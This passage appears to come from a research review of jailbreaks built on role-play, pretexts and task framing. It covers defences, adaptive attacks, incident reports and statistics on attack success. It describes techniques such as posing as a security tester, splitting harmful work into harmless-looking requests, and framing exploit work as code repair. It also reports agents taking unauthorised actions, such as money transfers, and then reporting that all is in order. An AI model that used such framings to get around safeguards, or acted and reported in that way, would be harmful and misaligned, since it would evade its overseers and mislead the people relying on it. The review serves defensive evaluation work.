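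The training data distinguishes requests that would help someone cause real harm from requests the model should answer because they matter only within the story, such as one for a magic spell. It contains 180 such examples and some ordinary role-play dialogues.

The table compares the original model with MD-Shield and two models trained on general safety reasoning. It shows attack success in percent, with role fidelity (on a scale from 0 to 1) in brackets where available.

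| Test | Qwen3-8B | MD-Shield | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 25.8 (0.95) | 8.6 (0.98) | 5.0 (0.93) | 10.9 (0.96) |
| New characters | 7.8 (0.97) | 4.4 (0.94) | 3.3 (0.94) | 3.3 (0.96) |
| SORRY-Bench role-play | 6.6 (0.92) | 2.3 (0.91) | 5.2 (0.70) | 2.7 (0.43) |
| Persuasion prompts | 40.7 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Jailbreaks shared online | 14.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 9.8 |

MD-Shield clearly made Qwen3-8B safer, but RealSafe-R1 had lower attack success in four of the five tests. The argument for refusing in character rests mainly on SORRY-Bench, where the two general methods lost much of their role fidelity. The test with new characters provides little evidence either way. The improvement there, from 7.8% to 4.4%, would be about three cases if each of the 16 characters had five tasks, as in the main benchmark.

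Qin and colleagues also tested SafePath, which inserts a short reminder to think about safety at the start of the reasoning trace. With SafePath, attack success on new cases rose from 25.8% to 33.0%. Forcing a safety word at the start of the trace had worked well on plain requests in the distilled models discussed earlier, but on role-play the model may still reason its way to complying despite the reminder.

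### The cost to harmless role-play

Qin and colleagues scored role fidelity on harmful requests, so a high score can mean that the character refused convincingly. The score therefore does not show how much useful role-play a defence prevents. A model could score well and still refuse to let a fictional poisoner threaten a rival.

Forcing "I" as the first token may push a story towards first-person narration and would break a script that has to begin with a character's name. With Howard and colleagues' check, at least 98.1% of the answers that weren't greedy refusals went through ordinary sampling, so the check leaves almost all of them unchanged, including creative ones sampled at a high temperature.

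Repeated checks are a concern for long stories because each check is another chance of a false alarm. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, the probe wrongly stopped 0.4% of answers on XSTest and at most 1.8% on seven benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and factual questions. None of these benchmarks consists of fiction. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 1,000-token scene with 40 checks would have a 3.9% chance of being interrupted unnecessarily. The false-alarm rate could be higher for a villain's dialogue, which may resemble harmful text more closely than a mathematics answer does.

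Testing matched benign requests in the same wrappers would better measure how much these defences impair answers to benign requests. Judges would need to score both whether the model refused and whether it completed the scene.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these trials used attacks that others had designed without the defence in mind. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that fixed prompts are written once, while a real attacker can read the model's reply, revise the prompt and learn where the defence is weak. In adaptive testing, the attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to get around it.

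*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and co-workers, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated searches and human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

An adaptive test can reuse existing attacks. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) takes one set of attacks and compares the ordinary way of choosing from it with choosing to suit the defence in use. It finds that an attack's strength depends on the defence, the set of attacks available and the number of attempts. An attack that is mediocre against an undefended model may therefore be the best choice against a defended one.

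The forced refusal token underwent two small adaptive tests. In one, the prompt banned the words that usually follow "I" in a refusal. In the other, optimised suffixes tried to make the model continue "I" with "am happy to help". Neither attack succeeded, although Llama-2 began one answer with "I'm happy to help!" before refusing. The team optimised the suffixes on Llama-2 and reused them on the other three models, which makes the test weaker for those models. A more serious limit is that ReNeLLM's task wrappers worked on three models without any adaptation.

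*HARC* states that it includes no adaptive attacks, and Qin and colleagues used a fixed benchmark that contains no long conversations. Chiniya and colleagues describe their AdvBench result as robustness under adaptive conditions, but AdvBench is a fixed list of requests.

Their detector also flags a prompt only when two scores are both high, so an attacker may need to lower only one of them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) exploited a similar rule in JBShield, a defence that looks for two concepts in the model's hidden states. An adapted suffix attack succeeded up to 53.4% of the time on Llama-3-8B, in settings where the reported success rate against JBShield had been 0%.

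The same paper proposes a replacement that compares 15 measurements along the refusal direction with those of normal prompts. To get past it, an attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping the measurements normal, and these aims conflict. Even when the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked, the strongest attack succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

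## Evidence from deployed systems

Users of deployed systems write their own requests and wrappers, whereas researchers choose them in laboratory experiments. Deployed models also usually have further safeguards around them. Evidence about deployed systems comes from chat logs, incident reports, court documents and the companies' own tests, few of which have the controls of an experiment.

### Prompts from real conversations

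The collection by Shen and colleagues contains prompts that people had shared as jailbreaks. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) instead searched ordinary chat logs, whose users had no instructions to attack a model. The team worked in four steps:

1. They took single-turn conversations from two large public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, in which OpenAI's moderation software had flagged the prompt or the answer.
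2. They gave each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept those that produced a harmful answer according to a safety classifier. About 16,850 prompts remained.
3. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 jailbreak tactics.
4. GPT-4 searched all the prompts for these tactics and for new ones, and software grouped tactics with similar definitions.

This produced 5,688 groups of tactics, with an average of 6.3 tactics per prompt. The tactics include writing genres, invented contexts, formatting demands and changes of style, so both role-play and task framing occur in ordinary use. Some users joked about the harm, put a content warning in front of it, or blamed the model in advance for refusing.

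A typical prompt combines several tactics, so the shares of role-play and task framing would overlap. In the student attacks described earlier, about half the conversations used personas, fiction or pretexts. This gives a rough idea of how common role-play is, but those students had been asked to attack a model.

Prompts from the chat logs contained more tactics than those from two automated methods, PAIR (4.6 per prompt) and PAP (3.9). Chowdhury and colleagues found that the parts of a wrapper strengthen one another, so experiments that test one technique at a time may underestimate what users achieve by combining them.

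The paper also concludes that real users use a wider range of tactics than automated methods do. The totals are weak evidence for this, because 16,854 prompts will contain more distinct tactics than 400. Per prompt, the chat logs yielded 0.34 groups and PAIR 0.41, but this comparison favors PAIR's smaller sample, since new tactics become rarer as a collection grows. Comparing samples of equal size would settle the question.

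The second step also removed every prompt that failed against Tulu2-7B, and the first excluded multi-turn attacks. The collection therefore shows what successful single-turn prompts look like, but not how often users try to jailbreak a model or how often they succeed.

### Pretexts in reported incidents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the operators of an espionage campaign had used its coding agent, Claude Code. They posed as security testers and split the work into tasks that looked harmless individually. The pretext gave them a plausible reason to ask for help with an intrusion, and splitting the work kept any single request from revealing the whole plan. An incident report can't show which technique mattered more, because there is no matching campaign without the pretext to compare it with.

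In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT's self-harm safeguards failed when their son presented his questions as material for fiction. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. If the allegation is correct, the case differs from most laboratory jailbreaks because the user was at risk, not testing a safeguard. Earlier messages in such a conversation can reveal that the story is a pretext, but single-prompt tests have no earlier messages.

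The most consequential case of 2026 involved task framing. On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

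Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Techzine that she was the only outside expert to have read the report behind the ban. She described a simple framing in which the researchers supplied code with known flaws and presented the request as ordinary code repair. Repairing code requires finding its flaws, so the task gives the model a legitimate reason to do much of what an attacker needs.

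Anthropic argues that the incident was minor. It found that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. The company had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but outsiders can check it on the publicly available models. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak got past a safeguard without giving an attacker anything new.

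Another dispute over Fable 5 concerned what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed shortly after the launch to have jailbroken the model with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak.

These cases show that pretexts and task framings work outside the laboratory. They can't provide a success rate, because failed attempts rarely lead to a report or a lawsuit.

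### Classifiers around the model

A wrapper that gets the model to comply may still fail against a separate classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for harmful content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage version for cybersecurity. A probe reads the model's internal state in all conversations and passes on those that seem related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines these conversations, and its judgment and the probe's result together determine whether the system blocks them.

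Two stages can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the probe flags 99% of them and 5% of the rest. It flags 990 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones, or about 50 false alarms for every correct flag. If a second, larger model confirms 95% of the flagged harmful requests and only 2% of the flagged harmless ones, 941 correct blocks and 999 false alarms remain. The larger model reads only about 5% of the traffic. The calculation assumes the two stages make mistakes independently. If both stages wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless requests, the improvement is smaller.

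Role-play in particular should be less effective against a classifier than against the main model. The classifier doesn't play a character or answer the request, so a persona or a prescribed opening doesn't create the conflict it creates in the main model. A framing can still mislead a classifier by making the request itself look harmless, as the code-repair framing did.

Anthropic responded to that framing with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's classifiers already deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, as a wide "safety margin". A jailbreak that only unlocks requests within this margin bypasses the safeguard without giving access to the dangerous abilities it is meant to block.

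Classifiers with wide margins block some legitimate requests. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

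On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Blocking a request therefore doesn't always produce a visible refusal, and a test that only looks for refusal phrases could count Opus 4.8's answer as a successful jailbreak of Fable.

OpenAI describes similar layers: refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of suspicious activity. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal state. Such classifiers use the same idea as the probes discussed earlier, but at scale.

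Anthropic has also removed prefilling from its newer models. According to its developer documentation, these models, starting with Claude Opus 4.6, reject requests that end with a partly written answer. Prefilling had been effective on older models such as Claude Sonnet 4. Users of the newer models can still ask for particular opening words, and anyone who runs an open model can set its first tokens.

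### Test results for recent models

Companies now test the whole deployed system, including its classifiers, and often measure how much effort attackers spend as well as how often they succeed. The table shows results for Anthropic's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. The first three rows come from SC Media's report on the launch of Fable 5, and the last comes from the system card for Fable 5.1.

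| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, Fable 5 | About 100,000 attempts over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on specific, simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty, Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak and no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |

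A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. If every attempt in the public bounty had the same independent chance of finding one, 100,000 failures would imply, with 95% confidence, that this chance was below about 3 in 100,000. Real attempts differ greatly in skill, so this figure is of little use for predicting what a well-funded team could do.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic's review found that in one, the model had identified and patched the vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were individually defensive or educational, such as a fix and the tests to verify it. The policy allows these requests too, so Anthropic did not treat them as failures of the safeguards. But the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign also split their work into harmless-looking parts. Even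 if each request is allowed, the combination may be harmful, though the parts in the Trajectory Labs tests did not add up to a complete exploit.

Anthropic also runs an automated attacker against its own safeguards. The attacker can call the model up to 400 times, learns when the safeguards block a request, and can return to an earlier point to try something else, which lets it adapt to the defence. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a directory in an isolated test system, so answers that sound harmful but don't work aren't rewarded. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

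According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Fable 5's classifiers before and after the June update and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of the government's view and includes no success rate.

These results don't cover requests outside high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology. For those requests, more depends on the model's own training. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has more permissive safeguards in the high-risk areas. In tests, it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which a professional pretext could exploit. Safety instructions in the system message of Anthropic's chat product improved the model's handling of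 harmful requests, which is one reason tests of a bare model can differ from what users encounter.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. These percentages count refusals, so they don't show how many of the remaining answers would have helped an attacker. According to the company's safety overview, the model is also more robust over longer sequences of actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in its discussion of alignment, that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

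Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes what is still one model with two levels of safeguards. Organisations can apply for the more permissive version, so a professional claim has to pass a review before it gives them access. This tests the claim more strictly than a model can from a sentence in a prompt.

### Agents and hidden unsafe actions

An agent can cause harm before it writes its final message. It might transfer money without permission and then report that the account is in order. Tests that check only the final message would count this behavior as safe.

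*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu et al., 2026) tested nine jailbreak attacks on agents built from two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. It measured unsafe behaviour in planning, memory and tool use as well as in the final answer. A defence could filter the answer successfully while these earlier steps remained unsafe. Unsafe content in an agent's memory can also affect tasks long after the conversation that put it there. The deployed systems described above use much larger models and more safeguards, so the size of the problem may differ there.

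Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that giving a model tools, memory and autonomy can make it more vulnerable. In many security applications, agents carried out tasks that their underlying models often refused when asked directly. One reason may be that the software around the model divides a goal into routine steps, much as a human attacker would.

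One possible safeguard is to remind the agent about safety just before it acts. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jailbreak Context Lingers* on 192 tasks in simulated workplaces. Each task had a version that offered an unauthorised action and a matched version in which the same kind of action was authorised. The researchers stopped the agent just before the action and continued from that point twice, once with a neutral reminder to review the remaining work and once with a reminder to check safety and permissions.

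The next table gives the results for six of the eight models, in percent. "Rescued" means the agent completed the legitimate work without the unauthorised action only with the safety reminder. "Still unsafe" means the agent took the unauthorised action with either reminder. "Harmless task lost" means the agent completed an authorised task with the neutral reminder but not with the safety reminder.

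| Model | Rescued | Still unsafe | Harmless task lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.5 | 85.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.6 | 28.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.3 | 11.5 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3 | 7.5 | 13.1 |

The reminder almost never helped Qwen3-14B, and with Mistral-Small-24B it disrupted harmless tasks more often than it helped with risky ones. A low figure in the middle column doesn't prove that the reminder works, because an agent that rarely takes the unauthorised action even without the reminder would also score low.

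The figures also don't isolate the effect of the jailbreak, because the table combines runs that kept the jailbreak prompt in the conversation with an equal number that replaced it with a harmless equivalent. Qwen3-14B acted unsafely in 85.7% of all runs. Even if it did so in every run with the jailbreak prompt, it must also have done so in about 70% of the runs without it. Much of its unsafe behaviour therefore had another cause.

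Wang and colleagues also tried to predict these outcomes from the models' internal state just before the action. For unsafe behaviour that continued despite the reminder, the best AUROC was 0.70, well below the 0.84–0.95 that Ri and colleagues achieved when predicting refusals from the first reasoning token. The tasks and methods differ, and an agent's outcome also depends on several later steps, each of which can change it.

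### Why laboratory success rates do not carry over

A reported attack success rate depends on which requests the test includes. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on its version of StrongREJECT, it removed all the examples that its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. Otherwise nearly every model would have scored close to the maximum. Suppose 800 of a test's 1,000 examples are removed this way. If a new model fails on 20 of the remaining 200, its failure rate is 10% on the filtered test and 2% on the full one, assuming it handles the removed examples safely. Neither figure is the failure rate in real use, where the mix of requests is different.

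Judge errors distort reported failure rates more as models improve. OpenAI traced some of the apparent failures of one GPT-5.2 version to the automated grader. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests, and a judge catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 3% of the safe answers, the reported rate is 0.95% + 2.97%, or about 3.9%. About three quarters of the reported failures would be safe answers. When half the answers are harmful, the same judge reports 49%, close to the true 50%.

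Even an answer that a judge correctly labels as harmful may give an attacker nothing that works. Anthropic and several partners have proposed rating jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes the attacker beyond other available tools, including weaker models;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how much skill and how many retries it takes to turn it into an attack;
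- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

The June technique would score low on the first criterion because, according to Anthropic, weaker models could do the same work. An attack success rate doesn't fully measure any of the four criteria. A technique that reveals only public information can succeed 100% of the time, while one that enables a serious attack may succeed only 1% of the time.

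The number of tries can change the result more than any of these factors. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 2.8% per try, the chance of at least one success is about 25% after 10 tries, 76% after 50 and 94% after 100. A model that resists 97% of single attempts may therefore offer little protection against someone who can try many times.

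The formula overstates the risk if some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose the average of 2.8% comes from one request in ten that succeeds 28% of the time, while the other nine never succeed. After 50 tries, nearly all of the vulnerable requests have produced a harmful answer, but the overall share is only about 10%, far below the formula's 76%. If tries are independent, the formula applied to the average rate always gives the highest share possible for that average.

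Struppek and colleagues tried each plain request 115 times on DeepSeek-R1 and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. If the tries were independent, the average success rate per try must have been at least 1.5%. That minimum assumes all requests were equally vulnerable, and the average must have been higher if some were more vulnerable than others.

Real attackers learn from each failure, so their tries aren't independent. This raises their chances of success, as the adaptive tests of defences showed. Providers can also respond between tries. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts that it considers high-risk, and Anthropic rewards researchers for reporting jailbreaks so that it can block those jailbreaks. If a provider stopped an account after ten failed tries, the attacker in the 2.8% example would succeed about 25% of the time with one account, but could return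 to 76% with five accounts.
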